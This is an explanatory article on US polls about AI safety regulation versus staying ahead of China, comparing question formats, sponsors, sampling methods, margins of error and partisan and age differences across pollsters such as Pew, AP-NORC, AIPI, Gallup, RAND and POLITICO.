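# Public opinion polls on racing China in AI, AI safety rules and government surveillance

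## What these polls ask and who runs them

Since 2023, US polls on artificial intelligence (AI) policy have repeatedly covered competition with China and government surveillance. The questions on China are about whether staying ahead matters more than developing AI carefully. Those on surveillance are about which government uses of AI on US citizens the public will accept, an issue that the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic brought into the news. News organisations, universities, commercial polling firms and advocacy groups all run such polls. Their headline numbers often seem to conflict, and much of this comes from differences in the questions.

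### The argument about losing to China

The polls bear on an argument that senior figures in Washington often make, that strict AI rules would hand the lead to China. President Trump made it in an executive order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), writing that to win, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He made it again in September 2026, a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reported that Trump wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins".

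When Trump signed the order, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, added a moral argument. He said the winner's values will shape AI everywhere and he did not want those to be "China's values of surveillance and centralized control", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump pushes back against states regulating AI with executive order* (2025). David Sacks, an investor who was Trump's "AI czar" and now co-chairs the president's science and technology council, has made the most specific case. He said in June 2026 in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and could lose the race if it creates an "FDA for AI", an approval agency like the one for drugs. A month later the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading American systems on several benchmarks. Sacks cited it as evidence against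 regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), and said bans on new data centers and the push for federal pre-approval of models were tying America "in knots".

Others answer this argument with polls. In *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Swartz (2026) answers Trump, Cruz and Sacks by name with surveys by his own firm, Change Research. Most voters in those surveys chose stricter rules even at some risk to the American lead in AI. TIME used a June 2024 poll to answer the same argument from technology executives and lobbyists.

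Sacks and Trump predict that rules will slow American companies and that China will then pass them. Polls can measure whether people would accept a smaller lead, or none, in exchange for safety rules, but not whether the prediction is right. The results depend heavily on how the question is asked.

### Three kinds of question

An **importance question** asks how much one goal matters without mentioning any tradeoff. For example, a poll might ask, "How important is it that the United States stays ahead of China in AI: extremely, very, somewhat, not very, or not at all?" Asking this about several goals shows which ones people rate higher, but not which they would give up, because a respondent can call every goal extremely important. House Speaker Mike Johnson told interviewers in September 2026 that AI needs "some guardrails, some safety measures" and that the country must not lose its edge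 over China. His answers to importance questions would correctly show that he supports both goals, but not what he would do if they conflicted.

A **trade-off question** makes people choose. Here is another invented example: "Which comes closer to your view? The government should require safety tests for powerful AI, even if China catches up. Or: The United States should stay ahead of China, even if that means skipping some safety tests." This form matches the argument in Washington most closely. But the answers apply only to the downside stated in the question. "Even if China catches up" describes a worse outcome than "even if it slows development", and "will" makes an outcome sound more certain than "might". The question also assumes that safety testing and staying ahead conflict. Someone who thinks that safety testing would help American companies win has no honest option except "not sure".

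An **agree/disagree question** asks people whether they agree with a single statement, such as "The United States should not let safety rules slow it down in the race with China." It can show that an idea meets little resistance, but it is poor at measuring how firmly people hold the idea against an alternative, because it doesn't offer one. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, which survey researchers call acquiescence. A majority might well accept the statement above and also its near-opposite, that companies should not skip safety tests to beat China. A statement can also combine two claims. One item in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) combines the claim that there is "a serious risk of losing control" of AI with the demand that Congress address it, so a respondent who accepts only the demand cannot answer accurately.

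Many polls use a variant of this last form. Respondents read a description of one proposal, with a sentence from supporters and a sentence from opponents, and then say whether they support or oppose it. This is a harder test of support than a bare statement, but respondents still don't have to choose between two goals.

### Who pays for the polls

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a nonprofit founded in 2023, has polled on these subjects more persistently than almost anyone. It also advocates what TIME calls "a more cautious path" in AI development. In a funding appeal that gives a 2026 base budget of $3.87 million, AIPI credits its polling with getting policymakers to take AI risk seriously. Slingshot, the public relations firm that handled AIPI's launch, says in *The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute* that it pitched the polls to journalists as exclusives to counteract loud voices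 in favour of moving fast. TIME's story on the 2024 poll was one of these exclusives.

Other sponsors have their own aims. Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies for AI safeguards, and Demand Progress campaigns from the left on privacy and corporate power. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, generally favours light regulation of technology. Gallup runs its main surveys on AI and national security with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works to keep the United States technologically ahead of China. YouGov and Morning Consult are commercial firms that poll both for clients and for themselves, so it helps to know who commissioned each of their surveys.

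Some other polls come from organisations with no policy campaign. Pew Research Center (2023) describes itself as a subsidiary of The Pew Charitable Trusts, its primary funder. AP-NORC is a joint centre of the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. Newspapers and broadcasters want a story, which biases them toward striking questions, but they do not need a particular answer.

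The wording of a question can change a poll's result so much that sponsors rarely need to tamper with the numbers. AIPI's June 2026 poll offered respondents a ban on new data centers in their community, in identical words, against two different alternatives. When the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was data centers with AI guardrails, which could include safety requirements and retraining for workers, 38% did. The difference is 19 points, and the poll's stated margin of error is 4.2. AIPI published both results and drew attention to the difference, but a sponsor could have published either result alone and still reported it accurately.

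*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the report on the same poll by its sponsor, the AI Policy Institute, describes the central questions as presenting regulation "with the counterargument attached", but the best-known of them includes no counterargument. On that question, 78% favoured mandatory guardrails and 8% favoured no regulation. The guardrails option mentions bioweapons and AI evading human control, while the no-regulation option does not mention any benefit of leaving AI unregulated, such as speed, innovation or an advantage over China.

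Pollsters can present competition with China as a reason for or against AI rules. Sacks treats the American lead as a reason to avoid rules. One AIPI question used it as a reason for restriction, asking respondents to choose between developers' freedom to innovate and "maintaining America's strategic advantage" by keeping powerful AI from the country's enemies. The second option was chosen by 71%.

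### Panels and populations

Nearly all these polls now take place online, and the main technical difference among them is how they recruit respondents. A probability panel is a standing group that people can join only by invitation. The pollster chooses whom to invite at random, often by drawing home addresses. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) is based on interviews with 2,140 adults from one such panel, AmeriSpeak, held online or by telephone between September 24 and 28, 2026. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up for surveys, and the pollster weights the sample to resemble the population. YouGov uses this method, and AIPI buys its respondents from opt-in panels through a marketplace called Cint Exchange.

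Online polls are more accurate when they recruit respondents at random than when people opt in. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* checked three panels of each type against known population figures, and the opt-in samples were off by about twice as much on average. Some of the error comes from people who answer carelessly or dishonestly. Pew's *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls from Bogus Respondents* (2020) used more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources. Between 4% and 7% of opt-in respondents gave bogus answers, according to Courthouse News' *Study Finds Online Surveys Vulnerable to Bad Data*, and these respondents tended to "approve" of everything, according to Pew's *Methods* (2020) newsletter. Pew runs a probability panel itself, so it has a stake in the comparison.

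Such answers distort the results of most AI questions only slightly. If 5% of a sample agrees with every statement, a true level of agreement of 50% is measured as 52.5%, and a true 80% as 81%. The distortion is much greater for rare opinions. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked* describes an Economist/YouGov poll that seemed to find a substantial share of young Americans denying the Holocaust, while Pew's probability panel found very few. Bogus answers cluster among respondents who claim to be young or Hispanic, so an opt-in poll's figures for those groups deserve the most doubt. The problem may also be growing. SSRS's *How machine learning and a parallel probability sample can help* warns that AI-powered bots can open many false accounts and take hundreds of surveys a day.

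Opt-in polls still have value. A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, quoted in *The Accuracy of Measurements*, concluded in 2013 that such samples had often done well in election polling but that the evidence was less clear for other uses. It cautioned that studies of older methods may be of little use in judging newer ones. In 2023 AIPI paid YouGov to repeat a set of AIPI's questions word for word, and the results matched closely. YouGov's panel is also opt-in, however, so this check could not reveal an error that the two share.

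The polls also represent different groups: all adults for AP-NORC, registered voters for Change Research, and likely voters (people the pollster expects to vote) for AIPI. Voters are older on average than adults in general, and worry about AI rises with age. In AIPI's June poll, 41% of those aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. A poll of likely voters should therefore show somewhat more worry than a poll of all adults, even with the same questions.

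### What a sample of 1,007 can detect

The margin of error covers only the error due to chance in who is sampled. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a result near 50%, it is 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ *n*), and the result plus or minus this margin contains the true figure in 95 samples out of 100. For AIPI's 1,007 likely voters, the formula gives ±3.1 points, but the institute reports ±4.2.

Weighting accounts for the difference, because giving some respondents more weight than others makes a sample behave like a smaller one. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), only 823 of the 1,007 respondents (82%) said they had voted in 2024. Weighting raised that share to 95%, so each remaining respondent counted as about a quarter of a person. The 55 Hispanic respondents each counted roughly double. The margin of error of ±4.2 points corresponds to an effective sample of about 545 people.

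Probability panels lose a similar amount of precision. AP-NORC's margin of ±2.9 points on 2,140 interviews implies an effective sample of about 1,140, again a little over half. Random selection helps by reducing errors that the margin doesn't cover. An opt-in poll's margin also depends on the assumption that, after weighting, the volunteers answer as a random sample would.

Results for each party have wider margins of error because they come from fewer respondents. If weighting reduces precision as much within each party as in the full sample, the margin is about ±7 points for both AIPI's 339 Republicans and its 362 Democrats. The margin for the gap between the parties is √(7² + 7²), or about ±10 points. This margin is somewhat smaller when the percentages are far from 50.

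| AIPI question, June 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Margin on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, over no regulation | 73% | 56% | 17 | ±10 |
| Formal review like that for new drugs, over light-touch oversight | 76% | 64% | 12 | ±9 |
| Export controls on AI to adversary nations | 61% | 72% | 11 | ±9 |
| Government national-security testing | 56% | 65% | 9 | ±10 |
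| Guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems | 88% | 83% | 5 | ±7 |

The 17-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 12- and 11-point gaps are barely statistically significant, and they are weaker evidence than they seem because the poll had 23 policy questions. Even if the parties agreed on everything, about one gap in twenty would be significant by chance.

Under the heading "Partisan differences are negligible", the AI Policy Institute names export controls as the widest partisan gap in the study, at 11 points, but its own toplines show a gap of 17 points on a temporary ban. A small measured gap also does not establish that the parties agree. On the off switch, the poll is compatible with anything from Republicans being two points more favourable than Democrats to Democrats being twelve points more favourable than Republicans.

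## How much the public cares about leading China in AI

Most Americans want the United States to lead the world in AI, but many of them do not feel strongly about it. For *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults from its probability panel how important it is for the country to be "the world's leader" in developing AI. The survey ran from June 22 to 28, 2026. Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) reports that 22% said extremely important, 21% very, 34% somewhat, 13% not too and 9% not at all. Pew's summary combines the top two answers into 43%. The top three come to 77%, close to the 79% in a Gallup survey who want the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

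The question does not mention China, but in the published questionnaire it follows a question about whether the United States or China is more advanced in AI, so many respondents probably had China in mind.

In Pew's poll, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, including people who lean towards each party, called American leadership extremely or very important. That 20-point gap is wider than the 17-point gap over a temporary ban on more powerful AI in AIPI's June poll, which had less than a third as many respondents.

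The gap between age groups is even wider. The share who called leadership extremely or very important rises from 26% of adults under 30 to 37% of those aged 30 to 49, 51% of those aged 50 to 64, and 56% of those 65 and over. Adults under 30 were more likely to call leadership unimportant (36%) than extremely or very important.

Young people's lower opinion of AI may explain some of this. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a probability survey of 1,320 adults conducted in June and July 2026. In that survey, 47% of those under 30 expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next ten years, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. AP-NORC's September poll also found more concern about the speed of AI development among people under 30 than among those 60 and over. AIPI's poll of likely voters suggested the opposite, but it asked a different question.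 It also used opt-in panels, which are least reliable for young people, so the two probability surveys are better evidence about this group.

### Why one survey gives 43% and another 72%

A survey by RAND, a nonprofit research institute, seems to show much stronger feeling. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 members of its American Life Panel to rate the importance of US leadership in AI development and use from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% gave it at least a 6 and 37% gave it a 10. RAND also asked respondents to rate how much Chinese leadership in AI would worry them, and 72% answered at least 6 and 38% answered 10. RAND concluded that the public shares the White House's view of AI as a must-win contest ("the answer is a resounding yes").

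The 72% includes everyone who answered above the midpoint of the scale. RAND's table shows what other cut-offs would have produced, but it numbers the eleven steps from 1 to 11 instead of 0 to 10. Subtracting 1 from each row's number makes the table match the percentages in RAND's text.

| Score for US leadership | Gave this score | Gave this score or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 37% |
| 9 | 7% | 44% |
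| 8 | 12% | 56% |
| 7 | 9% | 65% |
| 6 | 6% | 72% |
| 5 | 13% | 85% |
| 0 to 4 | 15% | 100% |

The share who consider leading China in AI important is therefore 72%, 56% or 37%, depending on whether "important" starts at 6, 8 or 10. Pew's 43% is close to the 44% who gave a 9 or a 10, so the gap between 43% and 72% is not evidence that the surveys disagree. The close match doesn't prove that they agree, though, because someone who would choose "very important" from a list of phrases might choose 7, 8 or 9 on a scale of numbers.

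On RAND's scale, 37% chose the highest score, but only 22% chose "extremely important" in Pew's survey. People may choose a 10 more readily than the word "extremely". The public may also have come to care less in the year or so between the two surveys. In Research!America's *How concerned are you with the possibility of China surpassing the U.S.*, the share who were very concerned about China becoming the leading power in science and technology fell from 45.7% in early 2024 to 38.7% in 2025 and 32.5% in 2026. That question is broader than AI, but the fall fits the lower figure in the later survey.

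RAND's conclusion goes further than its data. 37% of respondents gave a score of 10, which the scale defines as critical to the national interest and which is the best match for a "must-win" contest. RAND also wrote that the public seems to think winning the race should be "a top national priority", but neither question mentioned any other priority to compare it with.

In both surveys, American leadership in AI mattered more to men than to women, to older people than to younger people, and to people with more education than to those with less. In Pew's survey, 50% of men and 36% of women gave it one of the top two importance ratings.

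After adjusting for sex, education and age, RAND found that people who said they were more familiar with AI applications, such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars, rated American leadership higher but were hardly more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that many Americans want their country to be strong in AI because of what the technology offers, and that worry about Chinese leadership comes from rivalry with China in general. The first inference is weaker than the second, because people who already like AI may both use it more and want their country to be good at it, in which case familiarity would not be the cause. RAND also had only people's own estimates of their familiarity.

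Many Americans use Chinese products despite worry about China. RAND notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in the Apple and Google stores after its release in January 2025, and that a third of American adults say they use TikTok.

### Competing with China compared with other goals

AP-NORC's September 2026 poll asked how important six goals should be in the government's approach to AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that competing with China ranked last. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting American workers. Most also said so about limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. About half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

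That last figure is close to Pew's 43%, which counts the same two answers and also comes from a probability panel. Together, the two results are good evidence that a little under half of Americans see competition with China in AI as highly important.

Democrats and Republicans also differ in both surveys on how important it is to compete with China in AI. In AP-NORC's survey, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give high importance to competing with countries such as China and to economic growth, while Democrats were more likely to give high importance to limiting environmental harm. Similar shares of both parties gave high importance to human control, protecting workers and innovation.

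Like other questions about importance, the ranking does not measure what people would give up. Almost nobody opposes human control, but some people reject competition with China outright. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she did not see why the United States should reason, "Well, they're doing it, so we have to do it". Others may value competition mainly because it could strengthen the economy, and so rate the economy higher without being indifferent to China.

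A survey commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, an advocacy coalition of creative organisations, found a similar order. AI guardrails and copyright protection were more popular than the view that it is important for America to lead China in technology. Jones (2026) published the results in a Semafor exclusive, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*. The survey is weaker evidence than AP-NORC's ranking. The coalition represents actors, musicians, writers and others whose work AI threatens, so it gains if politicians believe that copyright protection wins votes. The comparison is also loose, because supporting a policy is different from rating a goal as important, and "technology" covers far more than AI.

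### Who people think is ahead

In Pew's June 2026 survey, 36% of Americans said China was more advanced in developing AI, and 12% said the United States was. Another 18% said the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026, for POLITICO) reported that President Trump said that month, "We are leading China by a lot". Even among Republicans in Pew's survey, 30% put China ahead and 17% the United States. Chatbot users were less often unsure than non-users, but 36% of each group put China ahead.

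Only about one American in eight told Pew that the country was ahead, although benchmarks still put the best American models slightly in front and David Sacks wants to protect an American lead of six to nine months. Some of those who want the country to lead must therefore want it to catch up, and a pollster who asks them about "keeping" the lead is asking them to assume something they don't believe.

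Another poll published that June, by the London consultancy Public First, found nearly the reverse among Americans. It surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Among its American respondents, 51% put the United States ahead and 24% put China ahead (Chen, 2026, *China's AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*). The remaining 25% did not know (Wilkins, *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI*).

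The answer options explain only a small part of the difference. Public First's three figures add up to 100%, which suggests that its respondents weren't offered the option of saying the two countries were level. But if all of Pew's respondents who gave that answer had chosen the United States instead, China would still have been ahead by 36% to 30%.

The rest of the difference may come from the wording or from who took part. Public First's American respondents have been confident about their country before. In February 2026 the firm polled 10,289 adults in five countries for POLITICO, which *Poll: Trump era tilts US allies toward Beijing* (2026) describes. Most of the Americans rated their country's technology above China's, including in AI, and 63% expected the United States to remain the dominant power in ten years. By contrast, nearly three-quarters of Americans in a Carnegie Endowment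 poll (2026) expected China to overtake the United States in power and influence at some point. Someone could hold both views, since "at some point" may be more than ten years away, but Public First's respondents again seem more confident than another pollster's, as they did on AI. Pew's figure is safer to use because Pew recruits people at random, though a disagreement this large leaves real doubt about what Americans believe.

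Few Americans expect AI to help their country against China. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of February and March 2026, 5% thought AI would have a positive effect on "U.S. competition with China" over the next ten years, and 43% thought the effect would be negative. Republicans' answers were similar, at 4% and 40%. The wording is ambiguous, because a negative effect could mean that the United States loses ground or that the rivalry becomes more dangerous. That may be partly why 30% were not sure, more than for any of the other twelve areas in the centre's surveys, such as jobs and medical research.

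Public First found that China came first in 11 of the 15 countries it polled. The exceptions were the United States, Japan, India and Vietnam. The firm did not poll in China.

| Respondents (pollster) | US ahead | China ahead | Equal or don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Pew) | 12% | 36% | 51% |
| United States (Public First) | 51% | 24% | 25% |
| Mexico (Public First) | 36% | 49% | 15% |
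| Canada (Public First) | 27% | 40% | 33% |
| France (Public First) | 27% | 40% | 33% |
| United Kingdom (Public First) | 26% | 44% | 30% |

The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes a "clear majority" for China in all 11 countries, but China's share is below half in the four shown here. China also led in the earlier February poll, where the largest groups in Canada, Germany, France and the United Kingdom expected it to be first to build superintelligent AI.

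People who think China is ahead do not necessarily trust its products. Public First measured net trust in each country's AI models, which is the share of people who trust them minus the share who distrust them. Japan ranked first at +22, the United States second at +16 and China tenth at −8, Chen reported.

These international polls mostly asked who is winning, not how much winning matters. In Public First's survey, the closest question to that was about data. Over three in four people said it was important for their data to stay in their home country, according to The Next Web. The survey also asked about people's main concerns for the next five years, and just over a third chose AI development, which ranked above geopolitical rivalries, according to GZERO Media (2026).

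## Choosing between AI safety rules and staying ahead of China

When pollsters make Americans choose between AI safety and speed, most choose safety, often by a wide margin. The margin tends to be smaller when pollsters say that the country could lose its lead by being cautious, and in one such poll Trump's most committed supporters split evenly. It is hard to tell whether mentioning China causes the smaller margin, because the questions also differ in other ways.

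Most Americans favor caution on AI when a poll question doesn't mention a rival country. In AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

Even when poll questions don't mention China, support for slowing or regulating AI depends on the wording. AI Impacts, a research group, compared several polls from 2023. In Public First's poll, 33% wanted to slow AI development, 39% wanted to continue at about the same pace and 11% wanted to accelerate. Ipsos asked which was the bigger risk, and 75% chose unchecked development, while 21% chose government regulation slowing AI down. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI* reported that 72% wanted to slow down and 8% wanted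 to speed up in the institute's first survey, which YouGov conducted in July 2023. Public First probably found less support for slowing down largely because respondents could choose to keep the same pace.

### AIPI's questions from 2023 to 2026

By September 2023, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) was asking voters about China. In its *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, 73% of 1,118 voters wanted to restrict Chinese companies' access to American cloud computing, and 9% wanted to keep allowing it. AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, said voters were concerned about AI's progress "but not about the U.S falling behind China", but none of the results in the announcement measured worry about falling behind. The support for restricting cloud access suggests that most voters did want to hold China's AI back.

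In the June 2024 poll that TIME published, 75% of voters in each party preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to racing ahead so that the United States would be first to have extremely powerful AI. But the careful approach in this question meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so someone who cared only about beating China could reasonably have chosen it. The question also left out the risk that the United States might come second if it took the careful approach.

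In another question in the same poll, which mentioned China, 50% chose the cautious option, which was for the United States to use its advantage in AI to stop any country from building a powerful system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Another 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China and gain a decisive advantage, and 27% chose neither. The cautious option assumed that America was ahead and could hold back every other country, including China, so choosing it did not mean accepting a Chinese lead.

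In January 2025, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,228 people to choose between two ways to "help the US retain a lead over China". *AIPI Toplines* reports that 45% preferred export controls and security requirements that would restrict China, 25% preferred subsidies and less regulation to speed up America, and 30% were unsure. Republicans (45% to 27%) and Democrats (47% to 22%) answered similarly. Both options were meant to keep the US ahead, so the question didn't test whether people would give up the lead for safety.

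AIPI's June 2026 poll asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and oversight won every time.

| Question | For oversight | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory guardrails, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Safety tests required before release | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review like that for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% |
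| Required review, or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Government-led standards, or company-led standards | 62% | 24% |
| Government testing for national security risks | 59% | 23% |

The AI Policy Institute's report lists the fear that rules would "cede strategic ground to China" among the main arguments against regulation, but none of the eight questions mentions China. The question on safety review and AI opportunity comes closest, since its introduction mentions leaders who want to "stay ahead of foreign competitors". The opportunity option mentions only helping American companies develop AI quickly. The safety option lists cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks and threats to critical infrastructure.

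The institute wrote that it had used split-sample experiments, in which different respondents get different versions of a question. But in its toplines it marks the questions that only some respondents got, and none of the eight is marked. If everyone answered all eight, the range from 59% to 78% reflects differences in policy as well as wording, and earlier questions may have influenced later answers.

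AIPI did mention China in a question about working with other countries on shared safety standards, which included opponents' argument that agreements could slow American progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". Respondents supported working with other countries by 55% to 26%, and Republicans by 49% to 33%. Overall support was lower than for any of the eight domestic questions. The mention of China may not be the reason, because the opponents also warned that foreign governments would gain influence over American companies. People are also divided on international coordination in general. Balara (2026) reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* that voters in a May 2026 Fox News poll split 51% to 49% on whether to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and that six in ten Republicans preferred to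 act independently.

When AIPI asked people to choose between a temporary ban on more advanced AI and no regulation, support for the ban rose from 48% in January 2025 to 63% in June 2026. The share preferring no regulation hardly changed (18% and 17%), while the share who were unsure fell from 34% to 19%. Some of the rise may be due to changes in the poll rather than in opinion, because in 2026 AIPI interviewed likely voters and asked about banning "more powerful" systems instead of "larger" ones.

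A sponsor can also produce a large majority for strict regulation by not offering a less strict option. Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), asked 750 Republican voters how the government should approach risky AI systems. Half chose a safety review like the one for new medicines, 41% chose government approval before release, and 9% chose "neither". The first two add up to 91% for strict oversight, but Republicans who wanted voluntary standards could only choose "neither".

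### Results from other pollsters

Gallup found the widest margin. In its 2025 survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant reducing the rules, according to Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Maintaining the rules was the choice of 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. The word "maintain" may have increased support because it implies that the country already has these rules and would lose them. The question also included only one downside of keeping the rules, slower development, with no mention of another country benefiting.

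Fox News (2025) asked 1,001 registered voters in December what the top priority of AI policy should be. They chose "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States" over "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations" by 80% to 19%. However, the careful option listed no downside, so respondents had to work out for themselves that it might mean losing the lead.

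When Fox's May 2026 poll asked about regulation without mentioning China, respondents again split 80% to 19%, this time for protecting the public interest over promoting innovation. So a large majority can favor caution even when a question names China as a reason for speed. Fox's margins are not directly comparable with Gallup's, because only 1% of Fox's respondents said they didn't know, compared with 11% of Gallup's, probably because Fox did not offer that answer. Among people who made a choice, those who favored caution outnumbered the rest by about four to one in Fox's poll and nine to one in Gallup's.

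Change Research has described the possible downside of stricter rules more directly in its questions. In March 2025, majorities of both voters overall and Republicans preferred stricter rules even if these made American companies less competitive globally. In April 2026, the downside in the question was potentially ceding the lead in AI to China. A majority of all voters still preferred stricter rules, but Swartz wrote only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, so Republican support may have been below half. The more serious downside may have put some Republicans off, or their views may have changed over the year, as Trump argued against state AI laws.

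POLITICO's May 2026 poll asked respondents to choose between ensuring that AI is safe and well regulated, even if China develops it faster, and developing AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Trump voters who identify with his MAGA ("Make America Great Again") movement split 42% to 42%, while 54% of his other voters chose safety, according to *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda*. When the same poll asked about regulation without this trade-off, only 13% of all Trump voters wanted the government to leave AI to the market. Many MAGA voters who would accept fewer safeguards to beat China must therefore still want some regulation.

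POLITICO polled again just after Amodei had called for a slowdown, with Public First interviewing 2,064 adults between September 13 and 15. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that 48% thought AI was "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted to continue because of the potential benefits. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported that Trump voters also favored a pause, but only by 44% to 40%, compared with 58% to 28% among Harris voters.

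That question did not mention falling behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that Americans were "split" when POLITICO asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. In the same poll, 63% saw a real possibility of AI destroying humanity, including 17% who thought it almost certain, 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. Some of the 63% may consider the risk real but too small to justify losing a lead.

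| Poll | Sample | Cautious option | Stated cost of caution | Rival named | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Adults | Maintain safety and data rules | Slower development | None | 80% to 9% |
| Change Research, March 2025 | 2,299 registered voters | Stricter rules | Less competitive companies | None | Majority for rules |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | Careful development | None | China and other nations | 80% to 19% |
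| Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules | Possible loss of the lead | China | Majority for rules |
| Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters | Protect the public | None | None | 80% to 19% |
| POLITICO, May 2026 | MAGA Trump voters | Safe, well-regulated AI | China develops AI faster | China | 42% to 42% |
| POLITICO, May 2026 | Other Trump voters | Safe, well-regulated AI | China develops AI faster | China | 54% for safety |
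| POLITICO, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Pause development | None | None | 48% to 31% |
| POLITICO, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Slow down | Possibly falling behind | Other countries, including China | Split |

### Whether a stated loss to China reduces support

The most lopsided results in the table come from questions that do not say the country would lose its lead, and the closest come from questions that do. This fits the idea that support for caution shrinks as the loss becomes more explicit, but it is weak evidence. The May 2026 POLITICO figures cover only Trump voters, who are less supportive of regulation. The polls were also conducted by different firms in different months, and some made it easier than others for respondents to decline to choose.

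Asking the same people twice avoids most of these problems. America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) asked 2,000 registered voters the same question twice in a survey conducted from May 11 to 14, 2024. McLaughlin & Associates ran the survey with Gingrich360, the company of Newt Gingrich, a former Republican House speaker. Respondents first said whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible or policies that limit its development. They then read that slowing down could make China and its Communist Party the world leader in AI. Asked which was the greater risk to Americans' safety, 43% chose China leading in AI and 36% chose rapid development at home. They then said whether they trusted the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI, and answered the first question again.

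| Group | For limits, before | For limits, after | For speed, before | For speed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66% | 50% | 19% | 33% |
| Republicans | 66% | 50% | 19% | 35% |
| Democrats | 64% | 50% | 24% | 36% |
| Baby boomers and older | 73% | 52% | 14% | 30% |
| Generation X | 65% | 46% | 16% | 36% |
| Millennials | 60% | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| Generation Z | 55% | 53% | 34% | 35% |

After respondents read about China, the lead for limits fell from 47 points to 17, with limits still ahead by 50% to 33%. This is the best evidence here that thinking about China weakens support for limits, because the wording of the repeated question barely changed. But the survey probably overstates how far the argument would move people in a real debate. Respondents read about a danger of slowing down but not about any danger of speeding up, and being asked the same question again may have made them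 think they should reconsider. The survey also had no comparison group that answered twice without reading about China.

Support for limits fell by similar amounts among Democrats and Republicans, but it fell by 21 points among baby boomers and older voters and by only two among Generation Z. Young people rate American leadership in AI as less important, so the prospect of losing it may matter less to them. In this survey, 53% of Generation Z saw rapid development at home as the greater risk, while 23% saw Chinese leadership that way.

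The two Fox polls show a similar pattern. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that voters under 30 were more likely than those 65 and over to choose caution when the alternative was a lead over China. When the alternative was innovation, 88% of those 65 and over chose to protect the public, compared with 66% of those under 30. Overall support for caution can therefore stay at 80% even when mentioning China changes who supports it.

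POLITICO's September poll also suggests that mentioning competition with other countries reduces support for slowing AI development. Respondents favored a pause by 17 points when the question didn't mention other countries, but were split when told that slowing down might mean falling behind. However, "pause" and "slow down" are different proposals, and the two questions gave different reasons for continuing. Public First's American respondents are also unusually likely to think their country is ahead, so more of them may have felt they had a lead to lose.

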